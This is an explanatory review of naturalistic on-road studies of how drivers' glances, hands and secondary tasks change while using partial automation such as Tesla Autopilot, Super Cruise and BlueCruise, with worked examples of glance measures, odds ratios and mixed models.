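# Driver attention during weeks and months of partial automation use: what on-road studies show

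## What does partial automation ask of a driver, and how is attention measured on ordinary roads?

Partial automation in ordinary passenger cars both steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Tesla's Autopilot, Volvo's Pilot Assist, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are examples. The driver remains responsible for the car and must be ready to take over at any moment, sometimes without warning. For about a decade, researchers have filmed people driving these cars on their own trips, often for a month or more, to see whether they keep watching the road when they have so little driving left to do. The researchers worry that people who see the automation perform well day after day will gradually stop supervising it and be unprepared when it fails.

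### What the car does and what stays with the driver

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control (ACC) with lane centering. ACC holds a speed the driver has set and slows the car to keep a chosen gap to the vehicle in front. Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car near the middle of its lane, while lane keeping assistance only nudges the wheel when the car approaches a line. *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), from PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US government, places these functions on the scale of SAE International, an engineering society. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary interventions such as emergency braking. Level 1 is ACC or lane centering alone, and Level 2, partial automation, is both working at once. The driver may stop supervising only at higher levels.

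At Level 2, the car does the sustained steering and speed control, but the driver still has to notice hazards, respond to them and take over when the automation fails. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (National Transportation Safety Board [NTSB], 2026) covers two crashes in which Fords running BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, hit stopped vehicles at highway speed. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it that way because the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual does not spell out this limit. A driver could watch the car slow behind moving traffic hundreds of times without learning that, above 65 mph, it may not slow for a car that has broken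 down in the lane.

Partial automation systems differ in whether the driver must hold the wheel. Autopilot and Pilot Assist require it, and the car infers whether the driver is complying mainly from small steering forces. Super Cruise and BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off on approved highways while a camera tracks the face and eyes. Ford offers both a hands-required and a hands-free mode in the same car. According to the NTSB, the hands-required mode has no restriction on road type, works up to 113 mph, and shows a first alert after 15 seconds without steering input. The hands-free mode works only on mapped, limited-access highways and up to 80 mph. In both modes, the camera system issues an alert after the driver has looked away from the road for 5 seconds, and ignored alerts escalate to braking. Looking forward for 0.2 seconds is enough to restart the 5-second timer.

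Drivers using hands-free systems must still watch the road. St. John and Householder (2026), in *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'*, reported in October that no passenger car then in production let the driver look away from the road indefinitely. GM plans to sell one that does in 2028.

Among the nine carmakers in PARTS, which account for about 80% of the US market but do not include Tesla, the share of new vehicles with partial automation rose from zero in model year 2016 to 33.8% in 2023. The feature was available on more than half of 2023 models, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). *BlueCruise Usage Skyrockets 88% as F-150 Drivers Lead the Hands-Free Charge* (Mixon, 2026) reports that Ford had 1.22 million BlueCruise vehicles on the road worldwide by early 2026, and GM (2026) put the number of Super Cruise vehicles in North America at nearly 750,000. InsideEVs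 counted 1.28 million active subscribers to Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the driver must also watch. Tesla is phasing out Autopilot, the subject of much of the research. In January 2026 it removed Autosteer, its lane centering function, from the standard equipment of new cars and kept only the cruise control (Electrek, 2026). The findings about Autopilot drivers therefore apply to people in cars that Tesla has already sold.

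### Why attention should change with experience

Psychologists studying radar operators found that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, often within the first half hour. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. A driver supervising partial automation on a quiet highway is in a similar position, with little to do but watch for a failure that may not occur for months.

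Complacency is a different problem, in which people monitor a system less than its real reliability warrants, usually after it has performed well for a while. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave the first experimental evidence of how it affects performance. Their volunteers tracked a target and managed fuel by hand in a computer flight simulation, while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions and sometimes missed one. People caught far fewer of these misses when the routine's reliability stayed constant than when it shifted between high and low. When monitoring was their only task, they caught misses very efficiently whatever the routine's reliability. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed later experiments and also found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affected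 experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

Laboratory experimenters assign the competing task, but drivers choose their own, such as using a phone or eating, and experience with the automation should affect that choice. Someone who has used the automation for three weeks and seen it fail once or twice has little reason to think that reading a message is dangerous, and may read more of them. The vigilance decrement should appear within a single long drive, while complacency should build from trip to trip, so a study has to follow the same drivers for weeks to detect it. Drivers who look away more often are not necessarily complacent, because they might do so only where the system can be trusted. The MIT claim of "functional vigilance" rests on this kind of argument.

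### Recording ordinary trips

A naturalistic driving study records people on trips they would have made anyway, with no experimenter in the car and no instructions about where or how to drive. Much of the published work on Autopilot, Pilot Assist and Super Cruise draws on recordings from one such study, the Advanced Vehicle Technology study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). When Fridman, Brown and colleagues described how it works in *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017), it had 122 drivers in 29 vehicles, 23 of them Teslas, and had logged 511,638 miles.

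The team recruited through flyers, online forums and word of mouth. Some participants let MIT install equipment in their own cars for more than a year. Others borrowed an MIT car for about four weeks. Borrowers had to commute on particular highways and pass a check of their criminal and driving records. They got about an hour and a half of instruction, then at least 30 minutes on a highway with a researcher beside them. They filled in questionnaires only before and after the month, so that the questions would not interfere with their driving.

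A small computer in the trunk starts recording each time the car starts. Three or four cameras film the driver's face, the driver's body, the road ahead and sometimes the instrument cluster, at 30 frames per second. The computer also stores position, acceleration and data on the vehicle's state from the car's internal network. Software synchronizes these streams so that researchers can match each frame of the driver's face to the car's speed and the state of the automation at that instant. The researchers discard trips by drivers who have not consented, trips that participants ask them to delete and recordings shorter than 30 seconds.

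The remaining video is far too much to watch; the MIT study already had 7.1 billion frames in 2017. Most analyses therefore use epochs, short stretches of a few seconds to a minute or so. Researchers may center epochs on an event, such as an alert or the moment a driver switches the automation off, to see how behavior changes around it, or they may sample at random from assisted and manual driving to see what is typical. Fridman and colleagues objected that earlier naturalistic studies had looked only at the seconds around crashes and near-crashes, and they built computer vision software to process whole trips, which they used alongside human coding.

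In human coding, a trained person steps through the epoch frame by frame and labels where the driver is looking (the road ahead, a mirror, the center screen, a phone), how many hands are on the wheel and what else the driver is doing. Ten seconds of video means 300 frames. A second person codes some of the same epochs independently, and the team compares the labels. Raw agreement flatters the coders, because drivers look ahead most of the time and two people would often agree by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

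$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. If two coders each label 80% of frames "on road", they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of frames. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69, which is respectable but less impressive than 90% suggests.

### Whose car it is, and who chooses the conditions

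Owners driving their own cars show settled habits. They chose the system, often paid extra for it, and have usually driven with it for some time before cameras are installed, so researchers learn little from the recordings about how the habits formed. In a loaned-vehicle trial, researchers know the day each person first used the automation and can compare the first week with the fourth. But a month is short, and borrowers are also getting used to an unfamiliar car.

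In both designs, drivers choose when to switch the automation on, and they tend to do it on easy stretches of highway. A simple comparison of assisted and manual driving therefore partly reflects differences between roads. Hybrid designs address this by adding a controlled condition to the everyday driving. For instance, the researchers might disable the system for part of the loan, or have the same volunteers drive a set route with and without it.

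Manufacturers' fleet logs provide another kind of evidence. According to the NTSB, one of Ford's programs records data once a second on approved highways, including speed, location, whether BlueCruise is on, and every alert about hands or eyes. GM counted 28.7 million Super Cruise trips over twelve months, far more than any video study has covered, and found that more than half of Super Cruise drivers use the system weekly. But these logs contain no video, so an eyes-off-road alert shows that the camera system classed the driver as looking away, but not what the driver was doing. Company averages also need care. GM reports an average of 24 minutes of hands-free time per trip when Super Cruise is engaged, but its totals, 7.1 million hours over those 28.7 million trips, come to about 15 minutes, and GM does not explain the difference.

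### The main measures of attention

Most results on glances are reported using a few quantities, and an invented example shows why the choice of quantity matters. Two drivers each drive for one minute at 70 mph with the automation on. Driver A looks down at the center screen twelve times, for one second each time. Driver B takes eight glances of 0.75 seconds each and then reads a message for six seconds.

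| Measure | How to compute it | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time off road | Off-road seconds divided by all seconds | 20% | 20% |
| Mean glance length | Off-road seconds divided by number of off-road glances | 1.0 s | 1.3 s |
| Share of glances over 2 seconds | Long off-road glances divided by all off-road glances | 0% | 11% |
| Longest glance | Duration of the longest off-road glance | 1.0 s | 6.0 s |

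Both drivers spend 12 seconds looking away, but during their longest glances A covers about 34 yards and B about 205. The mean glance length hardly reflects this difference. The share of long glances reflects it better, but it also depends on the number of short ones. If B added twenty quick looks at the speedometer, the share would fall to 3%, even though the six-second glance would still be there. Studies also differ on whether glances at the mirrors and instrument cluster count as off road, so two percentages are comparable only if the definitions match.

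The total time a driver looks away from the road matters, as well as the length of the longest glance. The NTSB found that in the last five seconds before one of the Ford crashes, in San Antonio, the driver repeatedly looked at the center screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, and looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total. No glance away lasted more than two seconds, but his eyes were off the road for more than nine-tenths of the time. The monitoring system classified him as attentive and gave no alert.

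Coders record the share of time, or of epochs, in which the driver has two, one or no hands on the wheel. The car's own reading can differ because a hand resting lightly on the rim may produce too little force to register. Task prevalence is usually the share of epochs in which the coder sees at least one secondary task, such as eating or handling a phone. It rises with the length of the epoch because the coder is more likely to see a task in a longer one.

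All the glance measures record where the eyes point, which is only a proxy for attention. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) collects evidence that drivers can look straight at a motorcycle and fail to see it, and that they can also take in a good deal through peripheral vision. Experienced drivers can hold a lane that way, but they react slowly when the car ahead brakes. This limit of peripheral vision matters more under partial automation than in manual driving, because the car now holds the lane while the driver still has to spot the braking vehicle.

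### From epochs to an odds ratio

Epochs from one driver resemble each other, because some people always have a phone in hand and others never do. A study with 10 drivers and 100 epochs from each does not have 1,000 independent observations. If the correlation between epochs of the same driver is 0.1, the usual correction divides the sample by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 92. Researchers allow for this with models that give each driver a personal baseline. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an epoch contains a glance over two seconds, a typical model is

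$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{ij} + u_i$$

where *p_ij* is the probability of such a glance in epoch *j* of driver *i*, *x_ij* is 1 with the automation on and 0 with it off, and *u_i* is that driver's own tendency to take long glances. The quantity of interest is the effect of the automation, β₁, and papers usually report it as an odds ratio, *e* raised to the power β₁.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If coders find phone use in 20 of 100 manual epochs and 40 of 120 assisted ones, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, in manual driving and 40 to 80, or 0.5, with the automation on, so the odds ratio is 2. The share of epochs with phone use rose from 20% to 33%, an increase of two-thirds rather than a doubling. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of shares for rare behaviors but differs more for common ones, so an odds ratio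 of 2 for something drivers do half the time describes a relative change much smaller than a doubling. An odds ratio also comes with an interval of plausible values. If that interval runs from 0.9 to 4.4, it includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference as well as with a fourfold rise in the odds.

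## Do drivers look away more when the car steers and keeps its distance?

Most recent comparisons find that drivers do look away more. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, reviewed 41 studies of manual and partially automated driving, with 1,482 participants on roads and in simulators. To pool results measured in different ways, they expressed each difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. With the automation on, drivers looked more at the instrument panel (by 0.66 standard deviations) and at other off-road areas (by 0.40). Only six of the 17 groups of drivers behind these figures drove on real roads, but the road and simulator results did not differ significantly. Vasta and Biondi found no sign that small studies with striking results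 had inflated the average.

The results on secondary tasks are less clear. In simulators, drivers took on many more visual-manual tasks with the automation on, a difference of 0.76. On real roads the difference was only 0.11, with a 95% interval from 0.29 more to 0.07 fewer, so the data are consistent with either a modest increase or no increase. In most of the on-road studies, researchers monitored the drivers or restricted phone use, so drivers had little chance to do what they would do alone in a car.

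In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) found that drivers did secondary tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, when partial automation was on than when it was available but off. They used only naturalistic recordings, in four sets: two of experienced users of the automation, one of newcomers, and one of people whose cars did not have it.

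### Which manual driving to compare with

Assisted and manual driving tend to happen on different roads, so Klauer, Han and colleagues (2023) argue in *Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2)* for comparing automated driving only with periods when the system was available but inactive. This removes the most obvious differences between roads, but the driver still had some reason for leaving the system off, so the periods may differ in other ways.

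The choice of baseline may explain a puzzling result in *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019), which analyzed two sets of recordings from the Washington, D.C., area. In the first, 50 people drove their own cars for a year. In the second, 120 people each borrowed a car with partial automation for four weeks. For the owners, the researchers paired each automated epoch with one in which the same driver had the system available but off, on the same day of the week and at a similar time and speed. For the borrowers, they sampled every period of automation use above 40 mph where the lane markings were visible. This gave them far more epochs, but without pairing, the comparison still included differences between drivers and roads.

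The motoring organization AAA (2020), whose foundation published the study, reports that the owners had 50% higher odds of doing any secondary task with the automation on, and 80% higher odds of doing a visual or manual one. They also looked at things unrelated to driving more often and for longer. The borrowers showed no such tendency.

VTTI, the Virginia Tech institute where Dunn and colleagues work, describes experienced users as almost twice as likely to drive distracted with the systems active. If that phrase is based on the 80% figure, it overstates the change, because the figure is an increase in odds, not in the share of epochs with distraction. For example, 80% higher odds would raise a share of 30% to only 44%.

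Klauer, Han and colleagues later reanalyzed both groups, keeping only the 82 borrowers who had used the automation for more than three hours. This time they matched automated epochs with epochs in which the automation was available but off. The borrowers, like the owners, looked away for longer with the automation on. The matching probably helped to reveal the difference, but other changes may have contributed, because the researchers had also dropped the lightest users and compared glance lengths only in epochs where drivers looked away. Inexperience may have played a part too, since the borrowers did more high-risk tasks as their hours with the automation grew.

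### What counts as off the road

Anderson, Glaser and Klauer (2024), in *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways*, studied 12 drivers, the Tesla owners among the 50 people who had driven their own cars. They coded 771 epochs of 30 seconds each on ordinary streets with driveways and intersections, 439 with the automation on and 332 with it off. They computed every measure under two definitions of an off-road glance. The first counted any glance that was not straight ahead as off road. The second counted glances at mirrors, side windows and the instrument cluster as on road. Both counted looks over the shoulder as off road, although drivers often make them to check a blind spot.

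| Average per 30-second epoch | Only the forward view is on road: automation on / off | Mirrors, side windows and instruments also on road: automation on / off |
|---|---|---|
| Total time off road | 6.9 s / 4.6 s | 3.9 s / 2.1 s |
| Longest glance | 1.8 s / 1.1 s | 1.4 s / 0.7 s |
| Mean glance length | 0.90 s / 0.70 s | 0.88 s / 0.56 s |
| Number of glances | 7.0 / 5.9 | 3.4 / 2.4 |

All eight differences were statistically significant, but their apparent size depends on the definition. Total time off road rose by half under the first definition and nearly doubled under the second, because the second left mirror checks out of both totals. Drivers used little of their spare attention to scan the traffic around them. Of the 2.3 extra seconds they spent looking away from the forward view, about 1.9 went to places such as the center screen, a phone or a passenger, and only about 0.4 to mirrors,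 side windows and instruments.

Some of the longest glances happened while the car was stopped. When Anderson and colleagues excluded epochs in which the car had slowed below 0.5 mph, the difference in the longest glance under the first definition shrank from 0.67 to 0.45 seconds but remained significant.

The increase also depended on what the car was doing. With the automation on, drivers looked away from the forward view for 2.9 seconds more on stretches without an intersection and 3.7 seconds more when going straight through an intersection. In epochs that ended in a turn, the difference was only 0.3 seconds, which could easily be chance. These drivers looked back at the road for a maneuver they could see was difficult, but not when going straight through an intersection, where another driver might still pull out in front of them.

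Anderson and colleagues also coded 146 ten-second epochs of the same 12 people on limited-access highways, and compared them with the last ten seconds of each street epoch. Under the second definition, drivers using the automation looked away for 0.95 seconds more on highways and 0.30 seconds more on streets, and only the highway increase was statistically significant. Road type therefore seems to matter, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates its effect because about a third of the street epochs ended at an intersection, where drivers look away less anyway.

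### How a few long glances disappear in an average

Gaspar and Carney (2019) filmed ten people who commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy interstate, and asked them to use Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable. Overall, the drivers spent 74% of glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. They took longer single glances with Autopilot on. Gaspar and Carney also added up the time drivers looked off the road within clusters of glances, because a driver who looks back only briefly between glances may take in little of the road, as happened before the San Antonio crash. The longest totals came with Autopilot on, but Vasta and Biondi report that the average total did not differ from manual driving. Gaspar and Carney suggest that partial automation makes drivers more willing to take occasional very long "outlier" glances.

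Noble and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2021 among 19 of the owners around Washington. Vasta and Biondi report that these drivers looked away more often and for longer in total with the automation on. Their longest glance away was also longer, but their mean glance length did not change. They were no more likely to do secondary tasks in general, though they were more likely to browse on a phone.

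Noble and colleagues also examined the functions separately. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) reports that they found the longer and more frequent glances when ACC and lane centering worked together, and that mean glance length did not change significantly with either function or with both. The agreement among the Virginia studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dunn, Noble, Anderson and Klauer and their colleagues all used data from the same 50 owners.

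The mean can stay almost still for a simple arithmetical reason. Suppose a driver's glances average *m* seconds, and with the automation on a share *p* of them stretches to *L* seconds while the rest stay as they were. The mean then rises by

$$\Delta = p\,(L - m)$$

If ordinary glances average 0.8 seconds with a standard deviation of half a second, and two in every hundred become five-second glances, the mean rises by 0.08 seconds (0.02 × 4.2). A researcher would need more than 900 independent glances in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. The mean also stays the same when drivers add glances of the usual length, even though they spend more total time looking away from the road.

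The longest glance is more sensitive, but it is likely to be longer when researchers observe more driving. A driver who uses Autopilot for most of a commute therefore has more chances to make their longest glance with it on. Anderson and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the longest glance within periods of equal length, and still found an increase.

### Glances at the touchscreen

Carmakers can measure drivers' glances on far more trips than human coders could watch on video. Ebel and colleagues used logs from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars, recorded between October 2021 and January 2022. A camera behind the steering wheel tracked the driver's eyes, while the car logged every touch on the center screen, its speed and steering angle, and whether the driver was using ACC, ACC with lane centering, or neither.

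The researchers grouped touches into one sequence if they were no more than ten seconds apart. They discarded sequences in which the automation level changed, and those with a passenger in the car, who might have touched the screen. This left 8,655 manual sequences, 770 with ACC and 714 with both functions. They counted only glances at the touchscreen between the first and last touch of a sequence, so the results show how long drivers look at a screen they are already using.

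The average glance was 12% longer with ACC than in manual driving, and 20% longer with ACC and lane centering. Earlier research associates glances of more than two seconds with higher crash risk. The odds that a sequence contained one were 2.7 times as high with ACC as in manual driving, and 3.6 times as high with both systems. The model's coefficients imply that on a typical trip, about 28% of manual sequences contained such a glance, compared with about half with ACC and 59% with both.

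Much of this increase came with ACC alone. Adding lane centering made little further difference on straight roads, but in curves above 100 km/h (62 mph), the average glance was 47% longer with both functions than with ACC only. A driver using ACC alone has to steer through the bend, so people seem to look away longer when the car does the work that would otherwise keep their eyes on the road.

Ebel and colleagues analyzed glance lengths on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of extreme values. On that scale, a typical average glance lengthened by about a quarter of a second, from about 1.25 to 1.51 seconds. Elsewhere they report a difference of 0.45 seconds in mean glance length, probably because they used an ordinary average there, which very long glances pull upward.

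Ebel and colleagues also conclude that drivers are more likely to take up touchscreen tasks with the automation on, but their analysis does not quite show this. They measured the share of sequences in which drivers used particular parts of the screen. The odds of using a map, for example, were 2.3 times as high under partial automation. They did not measure how many sequences drivers began per hour of driving, and the result would be the same if drivers began no more sequences but did more in each. Longer sequences would also contain more glances, and so more chances of one longer than two seconds. The increase in average glance length does not have this problem.

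Privacy rules also kept the researchers from telling one driver from another. If the people who used the automation most also tended to stare at screens, the model's estimate of the automation's effect would include some of that habit. All the drivers were Mercedes employees with special licenses for prototypes, and they knew the systems well.

*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) compares a computer model of a multitasking driver with eye-tracking and touchscreen data from February 2022 to February 2023. In these newer data, too, drivers' glances into the car were longer with lane centering on, and they were shorter at higher speeds. The model reproduced both effects but exaggerated the first, predicting glances slightly too long with lane centering and too short without it.

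### Studies that found little or no difference

Some researchers have found no effect. Vasta and Biondi's review includes a 2022 study in which Mueller and colleagues compared ten people driving with partial automation for an hour with ten others driving manually, and saw no difference in where they looked. A study with groups that small is likely to detect only a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, which is more than three times the effect on looking off the road in the pooled data, so it can rule out a very large change but could easily have missed a smaller one.

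In *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018) filmed 16 Tesla owners, 14 of them men, in their own cars for three consecutive days. All used Autopilot daily, mostly on highways. Their off-road glances with Autopilot on were "somewhat similar" to those of people tuning a radio while driving manually, so the result does not necessarily contradict the other Tesla studies.

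Engineers have long used radio tuning as a benchmark for how distracting a dashboard task may be, because it requires a driver to look away repeatedly. Habitual Autopilot users did not, on the whole, go far beyond that benchmark, which is reassuring. The comparison cannot show whether they looked away more than they would have in ordinary manual driving, but if they resembled people tuning a radio, they probably did. Shutko and colleagues also found that glances with Autopilot on were "substantially more variable," which would be expected if drivers sometimes looked away for much longer than usual.

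The difference in baselines therefore explains the apparent conflict better than differences in road type or glance definition. Gaspar and Carney also studied Teslas on a highway in the same early period of Autopilot, and they found longer glances when they compared Autopilot with manual driving. A different definition of "off road" could change the size of the increase, but Anderson and colleagues found an increase under both of their definitions.

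Shutko and colleagues also found that, with Autopilot on, one group of drivers kept their hands on the wheel most of the time and another mostly kept them off. How much drivers looked away was unrelated to which group they were in, so checking only for hands on the wheel would have revealed little about where these drivers were looking.

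## Where are the driver's eyes and hands when Autopilot is switched on and off?

A Tesla's internal network logs every change in Autopilot's state, so researchers can find the moments when drivers switch it on or off without watching thousands of hours of video. They can then compare assisted and manual driving just before and after each switch, with the same driver on the same stretch of highway in the same light. This removes most of the differences between drivers and roads that complicate other comparisons.

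But drivers choose when to take over. Someone about to leave the highway may look up first, so the seconds before a takeover may show more attention than Autopilot drivers usually pay, which would understate Autopilot's effect on attention. The seconds after it may include a lane change or an exit, which requires more looking around than ordinary manual cruising and would exaggerate the effect.

### From switching on to taking over

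In a series of papers, MIT researchers have studied Tesla Model S and Model X owners as they switch Autopilot on and off. The recordings come from the owners' daily driving around Boston, according to Carscoops. In the first paper, *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2020) studied takeovers that the drivers initiated. In *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer instead studied cases in which the automation gives up control, using cars with Super Cruise.

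In *Visual Attention and Steering Wheel Control* (2021), Morando and colleagues followed 16 owners as they switched Autopilot on, drove with it steadily engaged, and switched it off. With Autopilot on, the owners looked away from the road more often and for longer, and more often drove with no hands on the wheel.

*Tesla drivers are 'inattentive' when using Autopilot* (Smith, 2021) reports that, after an earlier incident in which a driver appeared to be napping in a Tesla, the company told the Independent that drivers at highway speeds typically get a warning every 30 seconds or less if the car does not detect their hands. A driver could therefore let go for up to about half a minute without ignoring a warning. A driver who ends Autopilot by turning the wheel already has a hand on it, but one who presses the brake may have both hands elsewhere and need to find the wheel as the steering assistance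 stops.

If drivers look away because Autopilot has taken over the steering, their attention should drop within seconds of switching it on, whereas if they tire of watching, as the radar operators did, it should fall over many minutes. In the disengagement recordings, drivers looked at the road more once they were driving manually again. This suggests that at least part of the drop is immediate, because a tired driver would not recover that quickly. However, drivers may have looked at the road more partly because of the maneuver they took over to make. Recordings of the end of a stretch on Autopilot also cannot show how attention changed at its start.

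### How the glance model works

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) describes a statistical model, built from 290 disengagements, that can generate artificial sequences of glances. Drivers initiated all 290 disengagements on highways, and none was an emergency takeover.

The model represents the driver's gaze as a series of stops, each on one target, such as the road ahead, a mirror, or the area down toward the lap and the center stack. The center stack is the column of controls in the middle of the dashboard, and in a Tesla a large touchscreen fills most of it. For each target, the researchers estimated how long the eyes stay there and where they go next.

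The second of these is a set of transition probabilities. In an invented example, a driver who looks away from the road might look down or at the center stack 60% of the time with Autopilot on and 40% with it off, and otherwise at a mirror or window. Glance length has to be modeled as a whole distribution, because an average would hide the few long glances. Morando, in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, had already fitted such distributions to recordings of people driving manually and with ACC and lane keeping assistance. The drivers' glances depended closely on whether the automation was on, whether they were following another car, and how light it was.

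The researchers estimated both parts of the model with Bayesian mixed models. Like the odds-ratio model described earlier, these give each driver a personal baseline. A Bayesian model produces a range of plausible values, each with a probability, instead of a single best estimate.

Mixed models are useful when some drivers contribute far more data than others. The model pulls each driver's estimate toward the group average, and it does so more strongly for drivers with few glances. In the simplest case, the weight on a driver's own data is

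$$w = \frac{n}{n + k}$$

where *n* is the number of glances from that driver and *k* is the variance among one driver's glances divided by the variance between drivers. If *k* is 9, a driver with 3 glances gets a weight of 25%, so three-quarters of the estimate comes from the group. A driver with 81 glances gets a weight of 90%. One person caught in a single long glance therefore has little influence on the result.

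To simulate a driver, the computer first samples a personal baseline. It starts with the driver's eyes on the road and samples how long that glance lasts, then samples the target and length of each following glance until it has filled the period. Thousands of repetitions produce a range of plausible glance patterns with Autopilot on and off. The simulated patterns matched the recorded ones across drivers. Morando and colleagues intended the model for safety analysis, in which simulated drivers encounter simulated hazards.

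A model of this kind can miss some dangerous behavior. In the simplest version, where the driver looks next depends only on where they are looking now, so the model doesn't account for a message left half-read. A real driver may keep returning to the message and look at the road for only a fraction of a second in between, much as the driver in the San Antonio crash kept returning to the center screen.

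### Longer glances, mostly down and to the center

Drivers' off-road glances were longer with Autopilot on than after they had taken over. The most frequent and longest glances were down or to the center stack. ScienceAlert reported that 22% of these lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4% after drivers switched it off. Ebel and colleagues cite the same research as finding that mean glance length rose by 0.3 seconds and the share of glances over two seconds rose by 425%, which is consistent with these percentages.

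If the 0.3-second rise in the mean refers to the same glances, most of the long ones were probably not much longer than two seconds. The share of long glances rose by 18 percentage points. If only those glances changed, each would have lengthened by about 1.7 seconds on average (0.3 divided by 0.18), for example from 0.8 to 2.5 seconds. Gaspar and Carney emphasized occasional glances that were far longer than usual. Some of these may have occurred here too, but if they made up most of the increase in long glances, the mean would have risen by more than 0.3 seconds.

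Drivers looked away for longer at a time but hardly changed how long they looked at the road between those glances. Suppose a driver alternates between looking ahead for 4 seconds and looking away for 0.8 seconds. The driver's eyes are then off the road 17% of the time. If the glances away lengthen by 0.3 seconds and the glances ahead stay the same, the share rises to 22%. To keep it at 17%, the driver would have to look ahead for 5.5 seconds at a time.

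Drivers also looked less often at things related to driving, such as the mirrors and side windows, with Autopilot on. Anderson and colleagues found no such drop on ordinary streets, where drivers using the automation spent slightly more time looking at mirrors, side windows and instruments combined. The type of road may explain the difference, but so may the choice of which moments to compare. A driver who takes over to change lanes will check the mirrors and the blind spot, which makes the manual period look unusually attentive and exaggerates the contrast with Autopilot.

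The researchers presumed that glances down or to the center stack were unrelated to driving. Many probably were, but a Tesla's center screen also shows the navigation map, so some may have been to check the route. The 22% is therefore not a measure of phone use. CarAdvice's *Tesla drivers take their eyes off the road when using Autopilot* reports that Gershon told Automotive News there was anecdotal evidence of drivers looking at their phones.

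Several news reports also got the units wrong. The 22% is a share of glances, but CarAdvice wrote that 22% of drivers looked away for more than two seconds. The 290 are disengagements, several of which can come from one person, but Smith and Business Insider's *Tesla drivers looked at the road less when using Autopilot* (2021) both gave the sample as 290 drivers. A result from 290 separate drivers would be much stronger evidence about Tesla owners in general.

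### Why drivers take over

Cameras record what drivers do before a takeover but not why they take over. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and of FSD Beta, an earlier version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving that also worked on city streets. Of these users, 82% used both systems. Nordhoff asked whether and why they disengaged each one, sorted the answers into 35 categories, and had a computer count how often terms for each reason appeared near terms for disengaging.

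One of the most common reasons, with 138 mentions, was that the driver expected the automation to fail and wanted to act first. But *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023), an earlier analysis of the same interviews, lists this reason only for FSD Beta. It also lists most turning situations, which had 186 mentions in the later count, only for FSD Beta. These answers are therefore of little use for understanding the highway takeovers that the MIT team filmed.

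The reasons that also applied to Autopilot included objects and events on or near the road, such as debris, construction or emergency vehicles (149 mentions), bad weather (75), and curves and hills (32). Interviewees also described passengers feeling uncomfortable (28) and the car braking hard for no reason (25). Some people took over for reasons unrelated to danger, because they enjoy driving or because the trip was nearly finished. Interviewees also mentioned accidental disengagements (10), in which the driver applied the wrong amount of force to the wheel. Autopilot requires some force as a sign that the driver is there, but too much switches it off.

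The counts are rough. A reason became a category only if at least five interviewees gave it, yet the computer found only two mentions for some categories, so it must have missed some. It may also have overcounted turning situations if it picked up phrases such as "turn it off." The interviewees came from online Tesla communities; 91% were men and 30% were engineers. They probably knew more about the system's limits than the average owner.

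*Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey of 628 people who used partial automation at least monthly in cars no more than four years old. 76% said they switch it off when they do not trust it, and 68% when driving is fun, but only 26% when they become bored and 22% when they notice they are getting sleepy. If people behave as they say, many leave the automation on when they are bored or sleepy and least able to supervise it, and any sample of takeovers will miss those periods.

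Lane changes probably account for many highway takeovers. *Characterizing the use of Tesla's Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022) covers 5,154 lane changes by 19 drivers in 691 hours of MIT recordings, about one every eight minutes. Autopilot can change lanes at the driver's request, but the drivers made more lane changes by hand than with this feature, even though they used Autopilot more than they drove manually. Steering into another lane by hand turns off the automatic steering, so a driver who prefers to change lanes that way will often make planned, harmless disengagements.

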